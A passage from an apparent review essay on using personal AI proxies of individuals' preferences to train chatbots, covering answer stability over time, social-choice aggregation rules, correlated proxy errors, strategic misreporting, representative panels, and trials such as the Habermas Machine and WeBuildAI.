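People can be unusual without belonging to a particular demographic group. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four language models fill in a personality questionnaire based on a person's Facebook posts. With the posts, the models' answers were not consistently more accurate than their default answers or general population tendencies. The models were most accurate for people who scored near the middle of a trait. For very high or very low scorers, their answers often stayed close to the middle or were accurate at only one end of the scale. The models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are now old, and Facebook posts are a much weaker source than an interview. The results still show why researchers should report errors separately for people at the extremes,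 since a low average error can hide large errors for them.

### Views that change over time

A twin represents a person as they were when the researchers collected the data. Even two weeks later, participants in the interview study gave a different answer to about a fifth of the GSS questions. Their scores on the five personality traits were much more stable, with a test-retest correlation of 0.95, partly because each score combines many answers. Judgements of AI responses may be less stable than either. In the small test described earlier, people repeated only 68% of their choices, even though repeating a choice by chance is easier with two options than with several.

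Group results can stay stable while individuals change their answers. In Twin-2K-500, 45.1% of participants refused the vaccine the first time and 44.8% the second time, and average demand for products at different prices was nearly identical both times. A developer who monitors only the combined result of many proxies could therefore miss that individual proxies no longer match their participants.

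Two weeks is too short for many attitudes to change, so most of the inconsistency over that period probably comes from doubt, inattention or misreading. Park and colleagues compared their retest with reliability estimates from GSS panels whose members answered the same questions every two years. For 108 of 131 questions, consistency over two weeks was higher than the reliability in the panels. The same questions tended to be unstable in both, which suggests that developers could identify early the topics on which a twin's answers will need checking most often.

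These comparisons do not show how fast a twin goes out of date. To measure that, researchers could ask some participants the same questions again after two weeks and others after a year. If 20% of answers differed after two weeks and 30% after a year, about ten percentage points would be due to changed views. A proxy without new data would miss those changes.

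## Turning many proxies' judgements into one training signal

A policy can train on only one score per response, or one label per pair, so a developer with 500 proxies needs an aggregation rule to combine their 500 judgements into one. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, compares such rules, and several of its results apply directly to proxies. But most of these results assume that voters cast their own votes, whereas a proxy can be wrong about what its person prefers. Many proxies can also be wrong in the same way, and a policy trained on their scores will move towards the responses they overrate.

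### The voting rule inside pooled training

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model to pooled comparisons implicitly applies a well-known voting rule, ranking responses by their Borda count. The paper defines this count as the average probability that people prefer a response to the others, which produces the same order as awarding points for rank. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a fixed set of responses, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

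Suppose there is a third, mixed answer to the question about the sore knee, which gives exercises and lists the signs that call for a doctor. Sixty people rank the answers direct, mixed, cautious, and forty rank them mixed, cautious, direct. With two points for a first place and one for a second, the mixed answer gets 140 points, the direct one 120 and the cautious one 40. The mixed answer wins, although the direct answer would beat either of the others by 60 votes to 40.

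A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failure to select the Condorcet winner among the violations that RLHF inherits from Borda. In this example, that failure helps the minority, who get their first choice while the majority get their second.

A minority does worse when it has a lot at stake and there is no middle option. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users are 80% of the total and each lose 1 unit of benefit from the information, while the other 20% each gain 20. The average gain is 3.2 units, but pooled training teaches the chatbot to leave the information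 out. If people always choose the response that benefits them more, their choices don't show how much more. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can then reliably rank responses by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) is more favourable to Borda because it assumes that people choose probabilistically, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Under this assumption, people choose more consistently when they care more, so vote shares reflect the strength of preferences and Borda-style methods have robust guarantees for total welfare. As with averaged weights, though, people who choose more consistently do not always care more.

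### Arrow's theorem and the 23 voters

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It produces a complete collective ranking without cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B, an axiom called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
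- No single person's preferences always decide the outcome.

Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which three well-known voting rules pick different winners. Four voters rank the options ABC, four rank them ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

Each of three voting rules puts a different option first. Borda count gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so the collective ranking is CBA. Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first-place votes (six). Four of those votes pass to A and two to B, so A beats B by 12 to 11 and the ranking is ABC. Ranked pairs compares the options head to head. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. These results form a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest, A over B, and the ranking is BCA.

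The example also shows how Borda breaks the independence axiom. If A and B are the only options, A wins by one vote. When C is added, B finishes four points ahead of A, although nobody's preference between A and B has changed. In a reward model, the scores of two responses therefore depend on which other responses were in the training data. If the developers fit a Bradley-Terry model to all 69 comparisons, C scores about 0.12, B 0.06 and A −0.17. If they leave out C, A scores 0.09 higher than B.

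Arrow's theorem still allows collective choice, and it doesn't make all rules equally arbitrary. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual conclusion that a developer who works with rankings should give up independence, which leaves many reasonable rules. The theorem also doesn't cover ratings. Averaging ratings satisfies a version of every condition, including independence, since the average ratings of A and B depend only on what people think of A and B. But averaging requires ratings that are comparable across people, and proxies trained only on comparisons don't supply them.

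### What each signal does to a minority

Suppose sixty proxies rate the direct answer 8, the mixed one 6 and the cautious one 4, and another forty rate them 4, 6 and 8. The developer can turn these ratings into a training signal for the policy in several ways.

| Signal | Answer it favours | Effect on the forty |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label for each pair | Direct | They lose every pair, and the label is the same at 51% as at 99% |
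| Share of proxies on each side | Direct, by a small margin | They lose unless the penalty for leaving the starting model is large |
| Mean rating | Direct (6.4, against 6.0 for mixed) | They would win if they felt more strongly |
| Lowest rating | Mixed (6, against 4 for the others) | They can block an answer, as can anyone else |
| Single winner by plurality | Direct | Their favourite never appears in the training data |
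| Two winners by a proportional rule | Direct and cautious | Their favourite appears beside the majority's |

Majority labels discard the most information. The direct answer wins all its comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model can always fit the labels better by raising that answer's score further above the others, and the policy then gives the direct answer almost every time. Fitting the model to vote shares instead keeps the score gap between neighbouring answers at about 0.27. With that gap, and a starting model that gives all three answers equally often, a policy trained with a KL penalty of weight 1 gives the direct answer 43% of the time, and one trained with a weight of 0.1 gives it 93% of the time. Majority labels can also fail to produce any ranking. For the 23 voters, they form a cycle in which each option wins once and loses once, so a reward model fitted to them gives all three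 the same score.

Mean and lowest rating are two points on one scale. In their paper on heterogeneous feedback, Park and colleagues describe a family of rules that combine N people's ratings r_1 to r_N into

(1/α) ln[(exp(αr_1) + … + exp(αr_N))/N].

As α approaches 0, the result approaches the mean. As α falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest rating, so the worst-off person decides. In the knee example, the direct answer wins if α is above about −0.2, and the mixed answer wins if it is below. A developer who publishes α discloses how much extra weight the worst-off get, although few participants could tell from the number how it will affect the result.

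There is some evidence that attention to low scores changes what a reward model prefers. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons that were half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, with nothing to show which was which. When they tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot, it preferred the harmful response to a safe one for 25% of the prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data. They also trained models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. When they judged responses by the bottom of that range, the better of two such models preferred the harmful response for 13% of the prompts, though accuracy on helpfulness fell by two percentage points. The minority in this experiment was a second criterion rather than a group of people, but the mathematics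 is the same.

Scoring each response by its lowest rating is risky with personal proxies, because one badly fitted proxy among 500 can rule out any response by rating it very low. Comparisons also don't determine the overall level of a person's scores. Adding 3 to all of one proxy's scores for a prompt doesn't change how the responses rank by mean score, but it can change who counts as worst off. The developer would have to collect some actual ratings or set every proxy's scale by a stated convention.

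Choosing several winners raises the same question. In the example, the direct and mixed answers have the most Borda points, so choosing two winners by Borda count leaves out the cautious answer, which is the forty's favourite. A proportional rule picks the direct and cautious answers, because it gives one of the two places to any group larger than a third that agrees on its favourite.

Proportionality can also apply across many prompts, so that a fixed majority does not win every time. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* analyses rules under which α% of voters who always agree with each other get their way on at least α% of the decisions. One of these rules, Proportional Approval Voting, gives 1 point for the first decision a voter approves of, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and picks the sequence of decisions with the highest total across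 voters. With ten questions and a constant 60 to 40 split, the majority decides six and the minority four. When models of different countries voted on Moral Machine dilemmas, such rules spread satisfaction more evenly than a single model trained on everyone's data, unless the countries already agreed.

This works best for training data when the questions cover different topics. The forty might get their way on medical caution and the sixty on political jokes. But if all ten questions are about sore knees, the policy learns to alternate between the two answers, and as in the earlier calculation, more people are disappointed than if the majority always won. The rules also count only whether people approve of a decision, so they do not ensure that the minority wins the decisions it cares about most.

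### Which rules tolerate wrong proxies

The rules described so far assume that the proxies' judgements are correct. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) ask which rules still give the right result when proxies make mistakes. WeBuildAI, a food-rescue system, motivated their work. Its models learned from roughly 100 comparisons per person and predicted about 90% of comparisons correctly.

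They assume that each person has their own true ranking and that the proxy produces a noisy copy of it. The probability of a copy is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs of options that it puts in the wrong order and φ is between 0 and 1. A proxy orders the person's first and second choices correctly with probability 1/(1 + φ), which is 80% if φ is 0.25. It makes fewer mistakes about options that are further apart in the true ranking.

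Under this model, Borda count is robust. If one option's average score is far enough above another's, the probability that the proxies reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of people grows. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, there were no reversals for φ up to 0.3. Some occurred at higher noise levels, but they quickly became rarer as the gap in scores grew.

Kahng and colleagues prove the opposite for rules, such as ranked pairs, that follow the head-to-head majorities whenever these contain no cycle. Suppose 100 people rank five answers. Sixty put the direct answer first and the mixed one second, and forty put the mixed answer first and the direct one last, so the direct answer beats the mixed one by 60 to 40. With φ at 0.25, the sixty people's proxies get this pair right only 80% of the time, because the two answers are neighbours in their rankings, so they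 cast about 48 votes for the direct answer. The other forty proxies almost never get the pair wrong and add less than one vote for the direct answer. On average, the mixed answer now wins by about 52 to 48. Chance could still reverse that with 100 people, but with 10,000 people in the same proportions, the wrong result is almost certain.

In this example, Borda ranks the mixed answer above the direct one even with perfect proxies, so the proxies' errors do not change the ranking. This makes Borda robust, meaning that it reaches the same result with proxies as it would with people, but not more accurate. A developer who thinks that the majority should win would consider both results wrong. Kahng and colleagues note that the two theorems are not directly comparable because they measure the margin between options differently.

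The advice also changes if people are all trying to estimate the same thing. In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah assume that one true ranking lies behind all the votes. Majority-based rules of the kind that fail above then need a number of votes that grows only logarithmically with the number of options to recover it reliably, and no rule can do fundamentally better. So the choice of rule also depends on whether raters disagree because their tastes differ or because they make errors about a shared standard. Error may be the better explanation when they judge, for example, whether an answer about knees is medically accurate.

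### Errors that proxies share

Kahng and colleagues' proof multiplies error probabilities across people, which is valid only if the proxies' errors are independent. Proxies built on the same language model are unlikely to have independent errors. If the model overrates long answers, many of the proxies will too.

Suppose that each proxy's rating of a response differs from its person's by an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two proxies have the correlation ρ. The variance of the average of N errors is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

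[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²]/N² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

The second term in the brackets shrinks as N grows, but the first stays the same. If σ is one rating point and the errors are independent, the average of 500 proxies has a typical error of 0.04 points. If ρ is 0.2, the typical error is 0.45 points, the same as for five independent proxies. Adding more people would hardly help, because the typical error can't fall below that of 1/ρ independent proxies, however many are averaged.

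None of the proxy studies described so far reports ρ, but it is probably not small, because the digital twins in the studies by Peng and colleagues resembled the generic model more than the people they were meant to imitate. A developer could estimate ρ by having participants judge a common set of responses and checking how often their proxies err in the same direction. Building the proxies on several language models might lower ρ.

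Voting does not remove shared errors either. If the proxies that misjudge a pair all err in the same direction, the majority can be wrong however many vote. Procaccia, Shah and Zick, in *Voting Rules As Error-Correcting Codes*, drop the assumption of random noise and derive worst-case bounds on how accurate a collective ranking can be, given the average accuracy of the votes. Their bounds also assume a single true ranking, so they do not apply when people really disagree.

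### Training a policy against the proxies

Errors matter more in training than in an ordinary vote because training selects for them. Suppose a developer generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest average score from the proxies. Among the candidates, true average ratings have a variance of 1 and the proxies' shared errors have a variance of 0.2. If both are normally distributed, on average one sixth of the winner's lead over the average candidate is error. The problem can be worse in reinforcement learning because the policy can move towards unfamiliar responses, such as the empty summaries that Li and colleagues' model produced, where the proxies' errors are probably larger.

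If optimisation continues, the score keeps rising while the real quality of the responses starts to fall. This is called over-optimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether several reward models are harder to exploit than one. A large reward model labelled pairs of responses in place of human judges. The researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators, then trained five smaller models on the resulting data, varying only the random seed.

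The researchers combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance between the models. They then picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. With noisy labels, the mean still led to over-optimisation, because one model that greatly overrates a response can raise the average. The other two methods did not. In reinforcement learning, those two methods prevented over-optimisation only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the quality of the responses.

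Developers cannot simply apply these methods to personal proxies. Coste and colleagues' five models all estimated the same judge, so any difference between them was error. Personal proxies also differ because the people they represent have different preferences. In the knee example, the ratings of the direct answer have a variance of 3.84. Subtracting half of that variance lowers the answer's score from 6.4 to 4.5, while the mixed answer stays at 6 because everyone gives it the same rating. Developers who subtracted the variance to guard against errors would thus overrule the majority without having decided to.

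One way to separate the two is to train several models for each person, use the cautious methods only within each person's set, and then apply the aggregation rule to the results. This multiplies the computation and helps only with errors that differ between the models. Models with the same pretrained base will still share some errors.

### Strategic answers

People who know how their judgements will count may not give them honestly. Suppose that three people's true ratings of a response are 3, 6 and 6. If the first person reports 0 instead of 3, the mean falls from 5 to 4, which is closer to that person's true rating, while the median stays at 6.

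The median is less safe against exaggerated ratings when it is used to choose between two responses. Suppose three people rate response X at 5, 7 and 8, and response Y at 6, 4 and 9. X has the higher median, 7 against 6. The first person prefers Y and can make it win by rating it 10 instead of 6, which raises its median to 9.

Voters can manipulate Borda count too, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out for pooled RLHF. Among the 23 voters, C beats B by 25 points to 24. If two of the nine who rank the options BCA report BAC instead, C drops to 23 points and their favourite, B, wins. An annotator who prefers C to A could do the same by marking A as better in a comparison.

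With proxies, a participant who wants to misreport her preferences has to do it in the data that trains her proxy. She cannot target a particular response, because the policy has not written it yet. She can only answer her few dozen questions as if she had different preferences, which her proxy will then apply to thousands of responses, including some where they lead to results she dislikes. This makes it harder to lie for a precise result, but crude exaggeration is still easy. If she always picks the shorter answer, even when she is unsure, her proxy will have large score gaps and therefore more influence on an average. Repeating some questions would not expose her if she lies consistently. Limiting each proxy's score gaps, as *LoRe* does, would restrict what she gains.

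*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines misreporting in a way that suits proxies. A labeller misreports by choosing a false set of preference weights before the comparisons are drawn, not by giving a false answer to a comparison already seen. Training is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. A weaker version allows a gain of at most ε.

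Park and colleagues show how far one person can sway the result by exaggerating when the lowest value decides. In their example, one person favours the first of two answers 60 to 40, and everyone else favours the second 80 to 20. Taking the lowest value for each answer and rescaling gives the first answer about 33%. If that person instead reports about 87 to 13, the first answer gets 60%, exactly what the dissenter wanted, however many other people there are.

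Their remedy comes from auction theory. Each person pays an amount equal to the harm their report does to the others, measured as how much further the result is from the others' reports than it would be if only those reports counted. Park and colleagues prove that honesty is then everyone's best strategy. Suppose three people's true ratings are 3, 6 and 6, the result is the average of the reports, and distances are squared. If the first person reports honestly, the result moves from 6 to 5, which adds 1 to each of the other two people's losses. The first person pays 2 and is 2 points from their own ideal, a loss of 4, for a total of 6. If they report 0 instead, the result moves to 4. Their loss falls to 1, but their payment rises to 8, for a total of 9.

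However, the scheme also charges people for honest dissent. The first person pays 2, while each of the two who agree pays only 0.5. In a system meant to give minorities a fair hearing, the people with unusual preferences would pay the most for stating them. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could collect these costs as a tax, or that a company could deduct them from annotators' pay. Their experiments did not test the scheme, which also assumes that people weigh money against a chatbot's behaviour in a known way.

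### Whose proxies count

An aggregation rule can only count the proxies that exist. If they belong to volunteers, the developer can select a representative panel from among them or keep them all and adjust their weights. Sana and colleagues compared both options in the experiment on PRISM mentioned earlier. Their method, Democratic Preference Optimization (DemPO), uses comparisons made by real people, but the same selection and weighting could be applied to proxies.

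DemPO borrows a procedure for selecting citizens' assemblies. An algorithm designs a lottery over all panels that meet the demographic quotas. The lottery makes the smallest chance of selection for any rater as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. The "Hard Panel" version draws one panel and trains only on its members' comparisons. The "Soft Panel" version trains on everyone's comparisons, weighted by each person's chance of selection, so a rater with a 30% chance counts three times as much as one with a 10% chance. In both versions, rating more responses does not give a person more influence. Averaged over all possible draws, the Hard Panel's training objective is the same as the Soft Panel's.

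The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model in each way. They evaluated the models on 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers. The panel's model, trained on 5,737 comparisons from 145 people, beat the model trained on all 57,750 comparisons in 61.8% of cases. It also beat a model trained on a ready-made US sample of 230 people in 57.6% of cases. The weighted version beat the model trained on all comparisons in only 52.0% of cases.

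Both versions aim at the same demographic mix, so representativeness can't explain the gap between 61.8% and 52.0%. The cause may be the particular panel drawn or differences in how training proceeds on a small dataset. The researchers drew only one panel, and their confidence intervals cover variation between questions, not between panels. Retraining with fewer steps did not change the order. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in the United States, fewer than its purpose suggests. The small gain from weighting may not come entirely from representativeness either, because the comparison model gave more influence to people who had rated more responses.

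Proxies would make some of this easier. Every proxy can judge the same responses, so nobody has more influence for having rated more, and a developer can try many panels without asking anyone for new comparisons. Weighting makes the average noisier, though. Suppose 90 of 100 participants are young and 10 are old, but the population is split equally between the two. Each old person's proxy must then count nine times as much as a young person's. If the proxies' errors are independent and equally large, the weighted average is as noisy as an unweighted average of 36 proxies. In practice, the ten old people's proxies will probably also be less accurate than the rest.

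Besides selection by lottery, Conitzer and colleagues mention letting stakeholders elect representatives or delegate their feedback to someone they trust. With proxies, a person who has no time for several dozen comparisons could name another participant, whose proxy would then count twice. Conitzer and colleagues add that some stakeholders, such as small children and animals, cannot easily give feedback and may need people appointed to represent them.

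## Trials in which personal models fed a group decision

Several research teams have used predictions about individuals to determine a result for a whole group. Some showed the result to the group's members, while others compared it with votes the members had already cast. Most of the trials are about political questions, and the result is a written statement or a ranking of proposals, not a trained chatbot. But a group may dislike the combined result even if most of the individual predictions were right, so these trials still provide evidence that can't be obtained from tests on held-out choices.

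### Statements chosen by predicted agreement

The AI company DeepMind ran the first of these trials, reported in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom and put them into small groups. Each member wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads. A language model with 70 billion parameters used these opinions to draft 16 statements meant to express common ground. A second model predicted how strongly each member would agree with each draft, and the system showed the group the draft with the highest average predicted agreement.

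The second model is a reward model that also takes the member's written opinion as input. To train it, the researchers had participants rate six statements per question on a seven-point scale, then turned the ratings into comparisons. Participants rated every statement twice, and the researchers dropped data from people whose two sets of ratings agreed poorly.

This model has the same parameters for everyone, so it is personalised by the person's written opinion instead of a user vector. The opinion is unusually informative because the person has just written about the same question the proxy has to judge. A proxy that supplies training data for a chatbot would mostly judge answers to questions its person has never written about.

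In one test, each member of a group of four rated three of the system's statements and the other three members' opinions. Participants rated their favourite statement above their favourite opinion 65% of the time, and 60% of the time on topics absent from the training data. This is a fairly easy comparison for the system to win, since the opinions were not written to please anyone else.

In a harder test, participants agreed slightly more with drafts selected using the personal predictions than with single drafts from the same writing model. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated this effect at 0.12, compared with 0.40 for fine-tuning the writing model.

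Even that small effect may not depend on predicting individual members' preferences, because a reward model can also pick drafts that almost anyone would find sensible. To check whether the statements depended on who was in the group, Bakker and colleagues silently left out one or two members' opinions. Those members agreed with the result 0.47 points less than the others on the seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same, so the statements did reflect particular people's views. But the writing model's prompt also lacked the omitted opinions, so the difference could have arisen entirely in the drafting. Scoring the drafts with strangers' opinions, while still giving the writing model the members' real ones, would show what the personal predictions add.

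The researchers also varied the rule for aggregating members' predicted agreement. Like the rules that Park and colleagues describe, theirs ranged from taking the mean to taking the lowest value. In a separate experiment, the choice of rule had no reliable effect on the average or the lowest rating that groups gave.

That null result probably arose because all 16 drafts were attempts at a compromise, like the mixed answer to the question about the sore knee. If one draft has predicted ratings of 6, 6, 5, 5 and 5 and another has 6, 5, 5, 5 and 4, the first ranks higher by both the mean and the minimum. The rules pick different drafts only when a draft pleases some members at the expense of others. A chatbot often has to make choices of that kind, such as whether to tell a joke or refuse, so the rule could matter more there.

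A statement can also win agreement without giving the minority what it asked for. In the example about speed limits, one of three participants wanted lower limits because of pollution and accidents. The system's statement included recommendations for stricter enforcement near schools and for teaching people how fast driving affects pollution, but it kept the majority's position that the current limits were appropriate.

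### An election among drafts

Two years later, much of the same team replaced the average with a simulated election. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe the system, called the Habermas Machine, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It turns each member's predicted agreement into a ranking of the drafts and combines the rankings with a voting rule. An essay about the system, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, points out that rankings avoid two weaknesses of averaging: different people's ratings may not be comparable, and people can exaggerate their ratings to sway the result.

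The researchers chose a voting rule under which near-identical drafts don't split the vote, because a language model that writes many drafts will produce some that are almost the same. Suppose three drafts give the direct answer about the sore knee in slightly different words and one gives the cautious answer. If the sixty people who prefer directness divide evenly among the three, each gets 20 votes, and the cautious draft wins a plurality vote with 40.

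The proxies' simulated election only produces a shortlist, which saves the members from reading dozens of drafts. The members then rank the shortlisted drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner. Each member writes a critique of the winning draft, the system drafts revised statements, and the members make the final choice in another vote. A round takes about 15 minutes.

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly assigned one member of each to write statements for the other five. These mediators received training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers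 accounted for length. The result shows an advantage over briefly trained members of the public, but the study did not test professional mediators.

The 155 outside readers found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings showed no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view, although the paper's summary lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages.

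In three sets of groups, people chose the statement revised using their critiques over the original 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether people just preferred a text they had worked on, the researchers ran another experiment in which people always wrote critiques but the system ignored them for some of the revisions. Groups ranked the revisions that used their critiques higher. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, minority opinions had roughly proportional influence on the first statements and more than proportional influence on the revised ones.

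The same essay reports that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly groups endorsed the statements. In the earlier trial, fine-tuning the writing model mattered more. But removing the election also removes any selection for general quality, so the essay's result doesn't establish how much of the benefit came from knowing what each member thought.

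The essay also warns that counting votes equally is not enough if the predictions are less accurate for some members. Language models may be less accurate about people who write non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words, which would be like giving those people a confusing ballot. As a partial remedy, the essay suggests that the election could use a range of possible preferences for each person.

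Group members were less divided on the questions after using the system than before, which did not happen when people only read one another's opinions. A proxy fitted to someone's initial views would therefore have represented a position they no longer fully held an hour later. This is a flaw only if the proxy should represent what people think after hearing others, rather than their first reactions.

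### Models that write a person's critique

The Habermas Machine still needs people to write critiques. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could write them instead, using data from 1,662 group discussions with 2,290 participants in the same line of experiments. Each discussion consisted of a question, the members' opinions, a draft statement, the members' critiques of it and a revised statement.

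The researchers fine-tuned two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to write the critique a particular person would write. The prompt contained the question, the person's opinion on it, the draft, and the person's opinions and critiques on other questions. For testing, the researchers set aside 330 discussions with 462 participants, none of whom appeared in the training data.

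A small model given the basic information and a person's demographic profile predicted that person's real critiques much less well than one given their opinions and critiques on other questions. Giving the model both the profile and these writings was hardly better than giving it the writings alone. This supports Leike's preference for background texts, at least for predicting what people write.

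In one example, a participant agreed that there should be a wealth tax but warned that rich people would leave the country if it was too severe. The fine-tuned small model's critique expressed agreement with the draft, on the grounds that it "captures the nuances of the issue well", but left out the warning. The fine-tuned large model's critique also expressed agreement but included the warning. Both got the participant's general position right, but only the large model's critique could have led to a statement that addressed the concern.

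### When two representatives count as equivalent

Jarrett and colleagues argue that similarity to the person's own words is the wrong test for a representative. They propose to compare outcomes. Let τ be the procedure that turns the members' contributions into a result ω, and let Q(ω) be a list of how much the result is worth to each member. The measure is

D = max over τ and Q of L(E[Q(ω) with the people], E[Q(ω) with their representatives]),

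where E is the average over the randomness in the process and L measures how far apart the two lists are. The maximum runs over all the procedures and valuations that the researchers want to cover. If D is zero, replacing the people does not change what the result is worth to anyone, on average.

This test is looser than requiring the representative to copy the participant's words, because it ignores differences in wording that don't affect the result. Suppose a participant would have written "Fine, but say when swelling means I should see a doctor", and her representative writes "Add a warning about swelling". The sentences share few words, but both should lead to the same revision.

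The test is also stricter in one respect, because a small change in wording can reverse the meaning of a request. "Fine, but don't say when swelling means I should see a doctor" is almost identical to the original but asks for the opposite. Small errors can also build up over several rounds, because each contribution responds to a draft that earlier errors have already changed. Jarrett and colleagues prove that a perfect copy would pass the test automatically, so the added strictness applies only to imperfect copies, which in practice means every proxy.

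The criterion of equal outcomes can miss proxy errors in large groups. If 60 people vote for the direct answer and 40 for the cautious one, replacing any single voter cannot change the winner. A proxy that always votes against its person's wishes would therefore pass if the developer replaced one person at a time. Replacing everyone at once is a better test, but errors in opposite directions can still cancel out. If ten proxies on each side vote for the other answer, the result is still 60 to 40. The criterion therefore measures something closer to population fidelity than to individual fidelity, and a participant who wants to know how her proxy voted would need a separate check.

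In the experiment, the researchers first replaced one member's critique with a model's and then replaced everyone's. A larger language model compared the revised statements with those based on the real critiques. Even the 1-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning came within 13% of the best possible result when one critique was replaced, but the difference grew to 30% when all of them were. Jarrett and colleagues attribute the small effect of a single replacement to the mediating system, which tends to disregard critiques that are unlike the others. Such a system limits the harm from a bad proxy, but it also gives little weight to an unusual critique from a real person.

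The researchers also estimated how much each replaced participant would agree with the resulting statement. Models without fine-tuning lowered this estimate significantly, but fine-tuned models lowered it little or not at all, even when they wrote every critique.

The researchers did not ask the participants for these estimates, but took them from the earlier DeepMind work's reward model, which predicts a person's agreement. One kind of proxy was therefore in effect evaluating another. Both belong to the same family of language models and come from the same series of experiments, so they are likely to make some of the same errors. For example, a critique that misrepresents someone could lead to a statement that the reward model wrongly predicts they will like.

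The experiment also simulated only the critique. Each representative had access to what its person had just written about the question, so it had much less to predict than if it had to generate the opinion as well. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They intend their models for testing decision procedures before people use them, and they reject using the models as substitutes for human accountability.

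### Food donations and policy proposals

Participants in the DeepMind trials wrote about each question before a model judged anything for them. WeBuildAI, the food-rescue system that motivated Kahng and colleagues' work on noisy votes, instead predicts participants' preferences about decisions they have not seen. Each participant's model ranks the organisations that could receive a donation, and a Borda count combines the rankings into a recommendation.

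The food rescue trial is close to the design that personal proxies for training would need, with real people, one model each and a stated rule. The models were about 90% accurate after roughly 100 comparisons per person. This is far better than the results for chatbot responses, even though some Community Alignment participants made more than twice as many comparisons. The difference is probably because a few facts, such as how far away an organisation is, describe every option in food rescue. Responses to arbitrary prompts differ in many more ways, so 100 comparisons cover much less of what a proxy would have to judge.

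Augmented democracy extends the idea to political programmes. People would train software agents to express preferences on many more proposals than the people themselves have time to consider. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested this with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 comparisons between 67 proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro.

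The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and predicted those of the other half. Llama 2 was the most accurate at 76.7%, and three of the others scored about 70%. In this test, the models knew only a person's demographics and political orientation and none of their earlier choices, so they represented types of people rather than individuals. They were more accurate for left-wing and college-educated volunteers than for others.

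For a group decision, it matters more whether such predictions help estimate what everybody wants. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the same study, scores each proposal by its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won. Win rates from a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding a language model's predictions for about 50 more people raised this to roughly 75%. With a quarter of the volunteers, adding predictions improved the result by only 7 to 10 percentage points.

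The large gain for the smallest sample doesn't require knowledge of individuals. Thirteen people make about 430 comparisons, so each proposal appears in about 13 of them, and its win rate has a typical error of about 14 percentage points. A model can reduce that error just by learning which kinds of proposal are popular. Gudiño-Rosero reports that the results hardly depended on which demographic facts the models received, which fits this explanation. Predictions based on a person's own earlier choices, which are closer to a personal proxy, improved the estimates more.

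The measure of success is also lenient. If three proposals have true win rates of 30%, 50% and 70% and the model estimates 45%, 50% and 55%, the estimates explain all of the variation, although they make a divided public look nearly indifferent. They rank the proposals correctly, which may be enough for choosing the most popular one, but a decision rule that uses the size of a majority would get the wrong input.

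### Similar accuracy, different pictures of the group

On online consultation platforms such as Polis and Remesh, thousands of people submit proposals and vote on those of others. Nobody can read every proposal, so the platforms already predict the missing votes and use them with the actual votes to find groups of like-minded people and points of agreement. In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) examined how these predictions affect the collective result.

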